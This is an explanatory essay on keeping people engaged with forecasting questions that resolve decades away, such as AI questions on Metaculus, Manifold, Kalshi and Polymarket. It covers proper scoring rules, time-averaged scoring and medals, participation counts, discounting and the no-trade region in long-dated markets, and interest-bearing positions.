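# Keeping forecasters engaged on questions that resolve decades from now

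## How forecasts are rewarded, and what a long wait takes away

In judgmental forecasting, people assign a probability to a future event and later compare it with what happened. They forecast elections, inflation and wars, as well as developments in artificial intelligence, such as how long computing power will keep growing exponentially or how quickly AI systems will move from human-level to superhuman ability. Organisers collect the probabilities and usually combine them into one aggregate forecast, such as the median. For questions that resolve within weeks or months, organisers have workable ways to get people to take part and take some care, but nearly all of these depend on the outcome becoming known. Some of the AI questions that people most want answered have horizons of decades, where a horizon is the time between a forecast and the date its question resolves.

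### Points, prizes and contracts

On a forecasting platform, people enter probabilities and earn points. Metaculus, one of the best known, publishes carefully worded questions and combines users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, administrators resolve the question, officially settling it as yes, no or a number, and the forecasters receive their scores. The scores count toward public rankings and medals, and most of this involves no money.

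A tournament adds a prize pool. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus, offered $10,000 for the forecasts standing on January 17, 2026. Metaculus also runs a Cup three times a year, with $5,000 in prizes for each four-month round.

Prediction markets reward forecasters through trading profits instead of scores. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, describe the standard contract on Kalshi, a US exchange: a trader buys it and receives $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The exchange takes no side, so every buyer needs a seller. A price of 50 cents works as a rough public forecast of 50%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit from buying and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to profit from selling. Traders can sell their contracts, called a position, early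 or keep them until resolution. Trading on the prediction markets registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

Almost all of the wait on a distant question is for the event itself, because settling a market takes little time. On Polymarket, another large exchange, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to object. Disputed cases take four to six days. Holders of the winning contracts then redeem them for $1 each, and the losing contracts become worthless.

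### Proper scoring rules

Awarding points or prizes requires a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score, and the obvious formula rewards exaggeration. It scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on 6. Someone who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72 under this formula, while someone who answers 5% averages 0.80.

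A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe; if every other report does worse in expectation, the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier and credit the first clear general statement to McCarthy in 1956 (the same McCarthy who designed the programming language Lisp). Two strictly proper rules matter most here. Let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

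Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

In this form, lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, while the log score has no such limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's log score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

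It takes only a couple of lines to show why honesty is the best policy under the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is q, and reports p, expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report. The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

Metaculus compares forecasters using the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. In tournaments, each person's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing.

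A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but properness alone doesn't determine whether they should bother to forecast or how hard they should work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* relays the complaint that, under the points system Metaculus used at the time, someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could finish ahead of someone who spent an hour researching one. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, replied that more predictions make the platform more useful, and that a small reward for taking part encourages them. Metaculus dropped points as its main score in late 2023, but no scoring rule ensures effort just by being proper. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) define the incentive to do research as the score a forecaster expects after doing it, minus the score they would expect from reporting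 their initial belief.

### A question that resolves at the end of 2046

Suppose a yes/no question about AI resolves at the end of 2046, twenty years from now. The crowd's forecast is 50%. One forecaster has done some reading and believes the probability is 60%.

If that forecaster reports 60%, their expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If they copy the crowd, they get 0.25 whatever happens. Reporting honestly what they concluded from the reading therefore improves their expected score by 0.01. On the Peer scale, where the best possible score is 691, it adds about 2 points in expectation against a crowd uniformly at 50%. In a market, the same belief looks more valuable because it gives an expected profit of 10 cents on each 50-cent contract, but the buyer's 50 cents stay locked up for as long as they hold the position.

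Delay also reduces the value of a reward. A payment of F dollars in T years is worth F/(1 + r)ᵀ today to someone who could earn a yearly return of r elsewhere. For a $100 prize paid in 20 years, that is about $46 at 4% a year and about $15 at 10%. These figures are for a guaranteed payment and leave out the chance that the platform will have closed or the forecaster will have died by then.

A long delay further shrinks the already small reward for improving on the crowd's forecast. If a sponsor promises to pay $100 times one minus the Brier score in 2046, a forecaster can secure $75 by copying the crowd, which takes a few seconds. Reporting 60% after doing research raises the expected payment to $76. The research therefore earns an expected extra dollar, worth 46 cents today at the lower discount rate and 15 cents at the higher.

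Part of this comes from the scoring rule, and a sponsor could choose a better one. Li and Hartline's group show that, when the payment is capped, the Brier-type quadratic rule can be very far from the best one for encouraging effort. The best rule for a single yes/no question bases the reward on whether the forecast falls on the correct side of the starting belief. In the 2046 example, such a rule would pay the full $100 to anyone on the correct side of 50%. Someone with no information expects $50 from it and the forecaster who believes 60% expects $60, so the research now earns $10 instead of $1. However, this forecaster would do equally well by reporting 90%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely weakening the incentive. The better rule raises the final payment but doesn't change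 the discount for waiting, so $10 in 2046 is still worth only about $4.60 or $1.50 now.

### What resolution does for a forecasting system

In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at a workshop on global priorities research, Benjamin Tereick says that once a question resolves, organisers can pay forecasters according to accuracy, find out which of them are accurate, and give them feedback to learn from. When a question runs for decades, the feedback and the evidence of who is accurate are delayed by decades, along with the payment.

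The delay weakens rankings as a reward as much as it weakens cash. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus awards accuracy medals for periods of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years and counts each question only in the shortest period it fits. A forecast on the 2046 question therefore cannot count toward an accuracy medal until the question is over. Metaculus rewards writing such a question more than answering it, at least in the short run, because someone who writes a popular long-term question earns credit every year that people forecast on it.

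Rewarding forecasters as soon as a question resolves can favor those who lean towards yes. Many AI questions have the form "will this happen by the end of 2046?", which can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with an even chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise certain to resolve no after five years. If five resolve yes this week, a forecaster who put 99% on all ten will look excellent next week, and the five misses will not show until the end. For this reason, Metaculus keeps a question that resolves early in its original medal period. It also averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. If a twenty-year question resolves yes after four years, a forecaster who held a steady 60% throughout keeps a fifth of the score that 60% would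 otherwise have earned.

Finding out who is skilled takes many resolved questions. Suppose the forecaster in the example is right that the chance is 60%. The event still has a 40% chance of not happening, in which case the crowd scores better. With the same edge on every question, this forecaster would need about 400 independent questions before their average advantage was two standard errors above zero. A keen forecaster might answer that many short-term questions in a few years. They could answer 400 twenty-year questions tomorrow, but those couldn't be scored until 2046.

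The best-known evidence of forecasting skill came from short questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the first two editions of the tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2010. The most accurate participants, as measured by Brier score, became known as superforecasters. A platform can use records like theirs for distant questions. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking the people who are most often right about near-term questions what they think of the distant one. This is a sensible stopgap, but it assumes that the skill carries over to questions that resolve decades from now.

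Metaculus tells its users that steady numerical feedback and regular practice can greatly improve accuracy. If the Metaculus Cup lasts long enough, someone who enters every one from 2027 onwards will have had about sixty rounds of results by the time the 2046 question produces one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction. The shortage of results also affects anyone who has to decide how far to trust the forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more but found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge.

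Precise wording helps with that last problem, but it can become outdated. Foresight Exchange, a market that opened in 1996, had a question on whether the US government would collapse by 2025. Years later the price still stood at 20%. Astral Codex Ten speculated that this was because one of the listed signs of collapse was a gold price of $2,500 an ounce, which could easily come about with the government intact. Metaculus can deal with some such problems by declaring a question ambiguous, or by annulling it if a key assumption has failed. In either case nobody gets a score, even after waiting twenty years.

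### The proposed remedies

Market operators can pay interest on positions, so that traders who tie up money for decades do not give up everything it would have earned elsewhere. A sponsor can subsidise liquidity by funding a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell, so that people can trade more without moving the price far. Interim scoring rewards a forecast years before the question resolves, by comparing it with a later forecast or with a nearer event that serves as a proxy for the distant one. Organisers can also ask conditional questions, which count only if a stated condition is met. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of having experts generate informative conditional questions about AI risk. Other methods score forecasters against each other. Reciprocal scoring rewards them for predicting what a separate group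 will say, and a self-resolving market pays traders according to a later trader's forecast without ever using the outcome. A sponsor can also replace the open crowd with AI forecasters or with a chosen panel paid for its time.

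## How many forecasters long questions attract, and why they stop

The best-known AI questions have attracted many forecasters despite the long wait for a score. By November 2025, about 2,800 people had forecast on *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, which the Metaculus user Anthony posted in 2016. The question is whether a machine will match graduate students when experts examine them all for two hours. Anthony's 2020 question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, had about 1,700 forecasters in October 2025. By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which is about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count, a single system has to meet several criteria, such as holding a two-hour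 conversation with judges who are trying to tell it from a human.

Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money called mana (Ṁ), has a copy of that last question. The copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, uses the same criteria and stays open until 2100, but it had only 23 traders and about Ṁ12,000 of trading in April 2026. Another Manifold question, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, had 48 traders and Ṁ6,329 of trading in October 2025, less than three months before its deadline. The distant question had about half as many traders but about twice the volume.

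Most questions about AI, or about work that AI may change, attract far fewer forecasters than the famous three, whether they resolve soon or not.

| Question | Runs to | People | Date of reading | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI out-forecast the Metaculus community? | start of 2026 | 48 | October 2025 | Manifold |
| Highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test for AI | end of 2026 | 724 | early 2026 | Metaculus |
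| Will OpenAI go bankrupt? | end of 2027 | 8 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Will a top machine-learning conference publish a paper by an AI? | end of 2027 | 118 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| How far will the best Chinese open-weights model trail the frontier? | end of 2028 | 5 | October 2026 | Metaculus |
| Will an AI beat professional forecasters in a tournament? | 2030 | 174 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
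| How many top labs will mention animal welfare in their AI guidelines? | 2034 | 19 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Labor's share of US business income | 2035 | 6 | October 2026 | Metaculus |
| Will AI resolve questions on Metaculus? | 2050 | 62 | June 2026 | Metaculus |

We can't tell from a handful of counts like these how a question's horizon affects the number of forecasters, because the questions differ in too many other ways, including age. The parity question took nine years to collect its 2,800 forecasters, and the AGI question had 1,499 on Metaculus in February 2025, about 400 fewer than it has now. A question's fame probably matters more than its age. In June 2026, 823 people had forecast on whether Keir Starmer would leave office that year.

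The fairest comparison in these figures is between questions that one person wrote, apparently around the same time. In October 2026, one user's list on Metaculus included three questions about the US economy in 2035, with six to eight forecasters each, and three about events up to the end of 2028, with five each. There is no sign that the later date put anyone off, though six questions are a very small sample.

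The subject may also put people off. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a sample of resolved questions and counted the predictions each had received a quarter of the way through its life. The median was 12 for questions from Metaculus' special AI section and 39 for the others. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that a Metaculus tournament on AI progress drew very few forecasts in its first round, despite a $50,000 prize.

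A question's closing date can also be much later than forecasters expect it to resolve. The AGI question closes in December 2199, but its median forecast in early December 2026 was April 2030, less than three and a half years away. The crowd on the parity question put the chance of yes at 96%. An extreme case is Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which formally runs to the year 3000 but resolves once the Metaculus question does. The large crowds have gathered on questions that they expect to be answered fairly soon. A question that can't resolve early is a better test of patience. One such question, on the human population five years after AGI arrives, had 41 forecasters on Metaculus in early 2026.

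On Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders bet real money, trading volume and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) would be more informative than the number of traders. No one seems to have published a comparison of volume or spread across AI questions with different time horizons.

### Forecasting once or for years

The headline figure on Metaculus is the number of people who have ever forecast on a question, so someone who entered a date for AGI in August 2020 and never came back counts as much as someone who revises their forecast every week.

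The AGI question clearly has some active forecasters, since its median moved from November 2032 in June 2026 to April 2030 by December. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small active group can move it, and the shift doesn't show that many people changed their minds.

Metaculus's data interface gives account holders the total number of forecasts on a question and the number of forecasters contributing to the aggregate at each point in its history. These figures would show how many people are active, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of short and long questions using them, so the share of forecasters who keep a distant forecast up to date is unknown.

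There are a few hints about how often forecasters return to a question. A commenter on another forum post, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, reported that few users updated their predictions. Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?* asks for two probabilities that the US will limit computing capacity before 2050, one if parity arrives by 2040 and one if it doesn't. In July 2025 it had 230 predictions from 52 people, or a little over four each. If Metaculus counts the two probabilities separately, the average person had visited about twice.

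Sempere and Lawsen suggest that one reason forecasters don't return is Metaculus' old points system, under which copying the crowd on as many questions as possible was often enough to gain points. They argue that forecasters who do this rarely go back to update, so the aggregate is "sticky" when news arrives. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same complaint, giving the example of a question that stands at 35.8% when news makes yes almost certain, but whose estimate is held down by copies of the old number.

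### Why a good score takes years of upkeep

Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands and averages the result over the question's scheduled life. In its example, a question runs for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on day one, enters 40% on day two and 70% on day three, leaves it unchanged on day four, and enters 80% on day five. On the Baseline score, which gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and almost 100 for a confident correct one, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27.

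On a twenty-year question, the same arithmetic can give people who leave a negative score even if they were ahead of the crowd when the question was hard. Suppose the forecaster who says 60% on the 2046 question, while everyone else says 50%, never returns. If evidence builds up, the crowd moves to 90% after ten years, and the answer turns out to be yes, their Peer score is about +18 for the first decade and −41 for the second, which averages −11.

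Another reader of Astral Codex Ten said the biggest problem with the scoring system is that a forecaster can get the probability exactly right and still lose points for not coming back. Metaculus suggests thinking of every day as a separate question. On that view, the forecaster answered the early questions well, then gave the same answer to ten years of later ones without reading the news. The scoring is consistent and still rewards honest reporting, but it requires much more work than a single forecast.

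Someone who checks the 2046 question once a month will make about 240 visits for one score. At ten minutes a visit, that is 40 hours. They could instead use those visits to forecast once on each of 240 month-long questions and get each score a few weeks later.

In explaining the scoring system it introduced in 2023, Metaculus acknowledges that users who forget to update may score poorly through lack of time rather than poor judgment. It keeps time-averaging because it wants to give readers accurate forecasts in real time, which requires people to update. Some forecasters defend this choice. One commented on the Astral Codex Ten post that the main purpose of such platforms is to gather information for the public, and that ranking individuals efficiently comes second. For a distant question, though, readers get a current forecast only if enough people keep updating.

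### Leaving a question without losing the score

In February 2025, Metaculus told users that they could withdraw a forecast when they did not want to be "on the hook" to update it. They keep their score up to that point and score 0 afterwards. If the forecaster on the 2046 question withdraws after ten years, they get +18 for the first half and 0 for the second, so they finish with +9 instead of −11.

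Withdrawal also removes a person's forecast from later aggregates. In an example from Metaculus' *FAQ*, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction falls to 50%, but earlier aggregates do not change.

Whether leaving early damages someone's ranking depends on coverage, the share of a question's life during which they had a forecast standing. The forecaster who withdraws halfway has a coverage of 0.5. Metaculus ranks people for its Peer Accuracy medals by

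(sum of Peer scores) / (sum of coverage, or 30 if that is larger)

The forecast therefore adds 9 to the numerator and 0.5 to the denominator, which is equivalent to a score of 18 at half weight. Until 2024, Metaculus used a plain average, which would have counted the same forecast as a full question with a score of 9. That discouraged people from joining old questions. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who averages +20 on 40 questions and joins another at its halfway point. If they do just as well on it, their time-averaged score for that question is +10, which would have lowered the plain average to 19.8 but leaves the weighted average at 20. The change matters most for questions that stay open for decades, since almost everyone joins those late.

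The minimum of 30 stops people from winning a medal through one lucky forecast, but it also means a single distant question does very little for a ranking. A Peer score of +20 with full coverage on one twenty-year question gives 20/30, or about 0.7. To avoid this penalty, a forecaster needs the equivalent of thirty such questions with forecasts standing from start to finish, and checking thirty questions monthly takes 360 visits a year.

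Platforms that rank people by their average Brier score also discourage forecasts on questions whose outcome is too uncertain. Sempere and Lawsen prove that forecasters who care about that average should skip such questions even if they know the exact probability. For example, someone with an average of 0.16 should forecast only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. A correct forecast of 60% on the 2046 question has an expected Brier score of 0.24, so entering it would worsen this person's average in expectation. Many questions about the distant future are at least as uncertain.

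### Medal periods and questions that end early

Metaculus introduced its medals for longer periods in November 2023. It groups questions of similar duration so that forecasters' records on long and short questions stay separate and newcomers start on equal terms with veterans on January 1. A five-year medal might cover 2016 to 2020. To fit a period, a question must open and be scheduled to close within it, though it can resolve up to 100 days later. Metaculus also considered medals for three and six months, but there were too few questions and the results depended too much on luck.

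Metaculus gives an example of ten five-year questions, five of which resolve yes in the first week. If those five were moved from their original period to a shorter one, an optimist who put 99% on all ten could win a medal for the shorter period long before the other five resolved no.

The medal rule doesn't stop people from gaming the scores themselves, so Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zero. Suppose five of ten questions resolve Yes after one week, and the other five run for the full 260 weeks and resolve No. An honest forecaster says 50% on all ten in the first week, then 1% on those that remain. An opportunist says 99% in the first week, then also drops to 1%. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution date, the opportunist would get about 97 Baseline points per question and the honest forecaster about 49, because the five early successes would count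 in full and the opportunist would be wrong on the other five for only one week out of 260. When the remaining time counts as zero, each early success is worth only 0.4 points, and the opportunist's average drops to 48, slightly below the honest forecaster's 49.

This protection disadvantages people who correctly expect something to happen quickly, because they earn very little for saying so. The clearest case is the AGI question, which opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrived on the median forecast date, in April 2030, someone who had been forecasting since the first day would keep about 5% of their average score up to then. Someone who joined in December 2026 would keep about 2%. Under the medal rules, the question belongs to a period that ends no earlier than 2199. Points and medals can hardly explain why 1,900 people have forecast on it, so presumably most of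 them are interested in the answer.

The scoring system may also change before a long question resolves. Since the parity question opened in 2016, Metaculus has replaced its main score and revised the formula for Peer medals, though it awarded medals retroactively, back to the site's founding. Readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted whether a platform would still exist after a century. One pointed out that this weakens the incentive most for questions about catastrophes, because the platform probably wouldn't survive a world war or collapse to reward the people who predicted it.

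### Scoring one early forecast

Metaculus has proposed two ways to reward judgment without requiring people to keep updating their forecasts. Once a question resolved, both would rank people by the Peer score of the forecast they had standing at a single moment early in the question's life.

One version scores forecasts at the end of the hidden period, when the Community Prediction first becomes visible. The hidden period lasts two or three days by default, but weeks on some tournament questions. Forecasters can't copy the crowd during that time, so they have to rely on their own research. Metaculus already defines a "spot score" that works this way, and on the parity question the spot-scoring time was December 3, 2016, two days after it opened. Anyone who arrived later has no spot score, and that must include most of the 2,800.

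The other version uses the forecast in place when 10% of the question's life has passed. This gives forecasters much more time to join, about two years on the 2046 question. However, they may be able to see and copy the Community Prediction. This version also works badly when the closing date is arbitrary. For the AGI question, 10% of the scheduled life ends in the middle of 2038, eight years after the median date for AGI.

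Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus ran a one-year contest in 2026 that scored entrants' forecasts as they stood at a January deadline. Entrants could keep updating after that, but later changes affected only the general leaderboards on Metaculus. A sponsor could run a contest on the 2046 question in the same way. Entrants would need to do their research only once, but they would still wait twenty years for the result, and the sponsor would need some other way to keep the public forecast current.

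Metaculus also proposed letting users decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether the question would count toward their Peer average, a choice they could not change later. This would help with the problem that Sempere and Lawsen describe, since people could forecast on a question where they expected to do worse than usual without harming their record. It would not shorten the wait or reduce the upkeep.

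The more recent changes deal mainly with old forecasts. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes an earlier Metaculus feature that lets users sort their forecasts by age and renew one with a click if they still agree with it. In June 2025, Metaculus announced "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal", and the post drew 70 comments, more than any other on its news page between February and October of that year. Forecasts can now carry a date on which the system withdraws them. Expiry keeps forecasts that people entered years ago and forgot from affecting the aggregate or those people's scores. But a forecaster who still agrees with an old forecast has to return and renew it to keep earning a score.

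That same month, Metaculus raised its minimum tournament prize from $10 to $50 to limit administrative costs. It gives the money this saves to higher scorers, so casual entrants with a small edge are now more likely to receive nothing.

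## The view that locked-up money keeps traders out

Keeping a distant forecast current on Metaculus takes time. On a prediction market it also costs money, because a trader's stake in the 2046 question normally earns nothing until they sell or the question resolves. Some economists think this explains much of why distant markets are thinly traded and their prices inaccurate. On this view, many people may know something useful about 2046 and be willing to bet on it, but they would earn more from a savings account. If that is right, the remedy is to pay traders a return while their money is locked up.

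### When a good bet is a bad investment

The forecaster who believes yes is 60% likely expects to make 10 cents on each 50-cent yes contract, which would be an excellent return if the 2046 question resolved tomorrow. But 50 cents in savings at 4% a year grows to about $1.10 by the end of 2046. The contract pays at most $1, so even a trader who is certain of yes would do better to keep the money in savings.

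In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) modeled this problem. In their model, p is the price, q is the trader's belief, and b is the amount a dollar today must become by the resolution date for the trader to be willing to wait. For someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, b is 1.04 for a one-year question and 1.48 for a ten-year one.

The contract pays $1 with probability q, but only at resolution, so it is worth q/b today. The trader buys only if that exceeds the price:

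q/b > p, which means q > pb

Selling works like buying the opposite contract, which costs 1 − p and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The trader sells only if

(1 − q)/b > 1 − p, which means q < 1 − (1 − p)b

Anyone whose belief falls between these two limits stays out. Page and Clemen call the gap the no-trade region, and it is b − 1 wide whatever the price. If waiting cost nothing, b would be 1, the region would vanish, and everyone who disagreed with the price would have a reason to trade. At 4% a year and a price of 50 cents, the limits move apart quickly:

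| Years to resolution | b | Buy if belief is above | Sell if belief is below | Highest price worth paying if certain of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 52% | 48% | 96 cents |
| 5 | 1.22 | 61% | 39% | 82 cents |
| 10 | 1.48 | 74% | 26% | 68 cents |
| 15 | 1.80 | 90% | 10% | 56 cents |
| 17.7 | 2.00 | 100% | 0% | 50 cents |
| 20 | 2.19 | no belief | no belief | 46 cents |

The forecaster who puts the probability at 60% would buy if the question resolved within about four years and eight months. If it took longer than 17.7 years, neither side of the trade would be worth taking, whatever a forecaster believed.

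Changing the price doesn't help. On a twenty-year question, buyers appear only below 46 cents and sellers only above 54, so they never trade. For each contract, a buyer and a seller together put up a dollar now, and the winner gets a dollar back in twenty years, which is worth only 46 cents today. For both to trade despite that joint loss, their probability estimates have to differ by more than b − 1, which is 4 percentage points for a one-year question, 48 for a ten-year question and an impossible 119 for a twenty-year one.

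*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) describes much the same obstacle as a participation constraint. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) expresses it using ψ, the fraction of a future dollar's value lost to the wait, which equals 1 − 1/b. A trader buys at price p only if 1 − p is greater than ψ, and sells only if p is greater than ψ. The buyer's largest possible profit is 1 − p, so if the wait costs more than that, a trader won't buy even if certain of the outcome. For a ten-year question at 4%, ψ is 0.32, so trade can occur only at prices between 32 and 68 cents.

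This is a problem for questions about unlikely disasters. If every trader thought an AI catastrophe within ten years had a 2% chance, nobody following the rule would sell yes contracts below 32 cents, so the market price could not reflect their estimate.

### Why prices drift towards 50%

The no-trade region is lopsided around the price. If a contract trades at 80 cents and b is 1.1, roughly a two-and-a-half-year wait at 4%, buyers need a belief above 88%, eight points above the price, while sellers need one below 78%, two points below it. Waiting costs the buyer four times as much because a buyer has to tie up 80 cents and a seller only 20.

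If more buyers than sellers drop out, that doesn't by itself mean the price falls, because a seller's money also buys more contracts. At this price, $100 pays for 125 yes contracts or 500 no contracts. If beliefs were equally common just above and just below the price, these two differences would cancel out for a small rise in b.

Page and Clemen's proof therefore needs a condition on how traders' beliefs are spread. Even without a wait, when traders with equal budgets bet to maximise their expected winnings, the price settles somewhat closer to 50% than the median belief. If beliefs form a symmetrical hump around that median, more traders have beliefs just above a price of 80 cents than just below it. Widening the no-trade region then removes more buying than selling, so the price falls. Below 50 cents, it removes more selling than buying, so the price rises. Page and Clemen also simulated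 markets of 10,000 traders, including cautious ones, and found that discounting pulled prices towards 50% in all of them, most strongly near 0% and 100%.

Antweiler explains the drift by the different amounts of money the two sides put at risk. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 22% risks 20 cents and expects to make 2, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks it is 18% risks 80 cents to make the same expected 2 cents, a return of 2.5%. If both could earn 5% elsewhere, only the first trades, and the price rises.

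### Selling before the question resolves

The model has only two dates, one for trading and one for resolution. Real traders can sell in between, which gives them a kind of interim reward. If the forecaster who puts the probability at 60% expects others to agree within a year, they can buy at 50 cents and sell at 60, for a 20% gain that doesn't depend on how the question resolves.

Someone has to hold each contract until 2046, however often it changes hands. A yes contract and a no contract are together worth a dollar both this year and next, so their holders jointly give up 4 cents a year. Resale doesn't remove that loss, but it reduces how much buyers and sellers have to disagree before they will trade. If both plan to get out after a year, their guesses about next year's price need to differ by only a little over 4 points, and people can easily disagree by that much about where opinion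 is heading. The 17.7-year limit therefore applies to traders who intend to hold until the end, and a distant market can survive without them. But its traders are then betting on what people will think next year, so someone whose only insight is about 2046 itself has to hope that others notice it soon.

Page and Clemen also point out that people traded at prices the model rules out. If savings pay 5%, nobody in the model should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year or more to run, or sell one for less than 5 cents. Some of these traders may be unusually patient, and others may enjoy gambling or want to move a price that the public watches. If they are the people who remain after ordinary investors leave, a market on a distant question could look reasonably busy and still have an inaccurate price.

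### Evidence from Intrade and Polymarket

Page and Clemen tested the model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an online exchange that has since closed. The markets had 512,612 transactions in total. They opened between August 2002 and February 2007 and covered sport, politics and other subjects. They ran for 205 days on average, and the longest ran for 649 days.

Prices were too close to 50%. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The bias was much larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, and only slight in the rest. Page and Clemen had no explanation for the difference, and nothing in the model suggests that locking up money costs traders more in political markets than in sports markets.

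These figures pool all the horizons. Page and Clemen also compared prices more than 100 days before expiry with later prices, and the bias was stronger in the earlier ones, in both political and non-political markets. They show this comparison in graphs. They also fitted a curve whose bend depends on the number of days left, which implies that an 80-cent contract paid out about 84% of the time with 20 days left and about 92% with 300 days left. The 92% figure is very rough because the published coefficient has only one significant digit, so anything from 88% to 97% would fit. The curve also breaks down at horizons of a few years, so it can't be used to estimate the bias for a twenty-year question.

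Traders who disliked waiting would also have found the bias hard to exploit. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. This fits the idea that the bias persisted because traders were impatient, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

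More direct evidence comes from contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of Polymarket's question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a "no" contract cost about 96 cents. Buying $1,000 of these contracts would return about 4.2% but lock up the money for most of the year. That delay seems a more plausible explanation for the price than a 4% chance of the Second Coming within the year.

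Gebele and Matthes looked for the same discount across Polymarket. They selected markets where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and didn't later collapse, and assumed that the highest prices at each horizon reflected the least doubt about the outcome. They used the gap between those prices and a dollar to estimate the discount traders demand for waiting. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or above, the gap between how often they paid out and what they cost grew by about 1.7 points for every extra 100 days. Correcting for the estimated discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on how they fitted a line to the highest prices. The result held when they estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to others.

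The discounts correspond to returns of roughly 3% to 7% a year, much less than the rates that would have wiped out the profits on Intrade. This is partly because the most patient traders offer the highest prices. However, the discounts could also overstate impatience, since a distant "certainty" may be a little less certain than a near one, and some of the discount would then reflect doubt.

Even so, removing the discount barely improved overall accuracy. For prices more than 180 days from settlement, the Brier score went from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Calibration improved more, with the squared gap between prices and actual frequencies shrinking by 20%. Most of the error at long range came from not knowing what would happen, and paying interest could reduce that error only by attracting traders who know more.

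### Interest on positions

On October 10, 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on cash and on open positions in any of its markets, at an announced rate of 4.05%. By early December 2026, it was paying 3.50% in its prediction markets to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. An AI question that resolves far in the future would qualify too if Kalshi listed it.

Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a 4% "holding reward", but only in markets that it selects. It says the reward is meant to keep long-term pricing accurate, and it pays for it from its own treasury. The list it published in early 2026 had 13 events, including the 2028 US presidential election, the 2026 midterms, a ceasefire in Ukraine and the departure of several national leaders. None was about AI or ran past 2028. In Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a trader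 complains that buyers in all other markets get no reward and so have to demand a discount.

Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so traders can't count on earning 4% until 2046. This matters less if rates elsewhere move in the same direction, because the gap between the exchanges' rates and those elsewhere keeps traders out.

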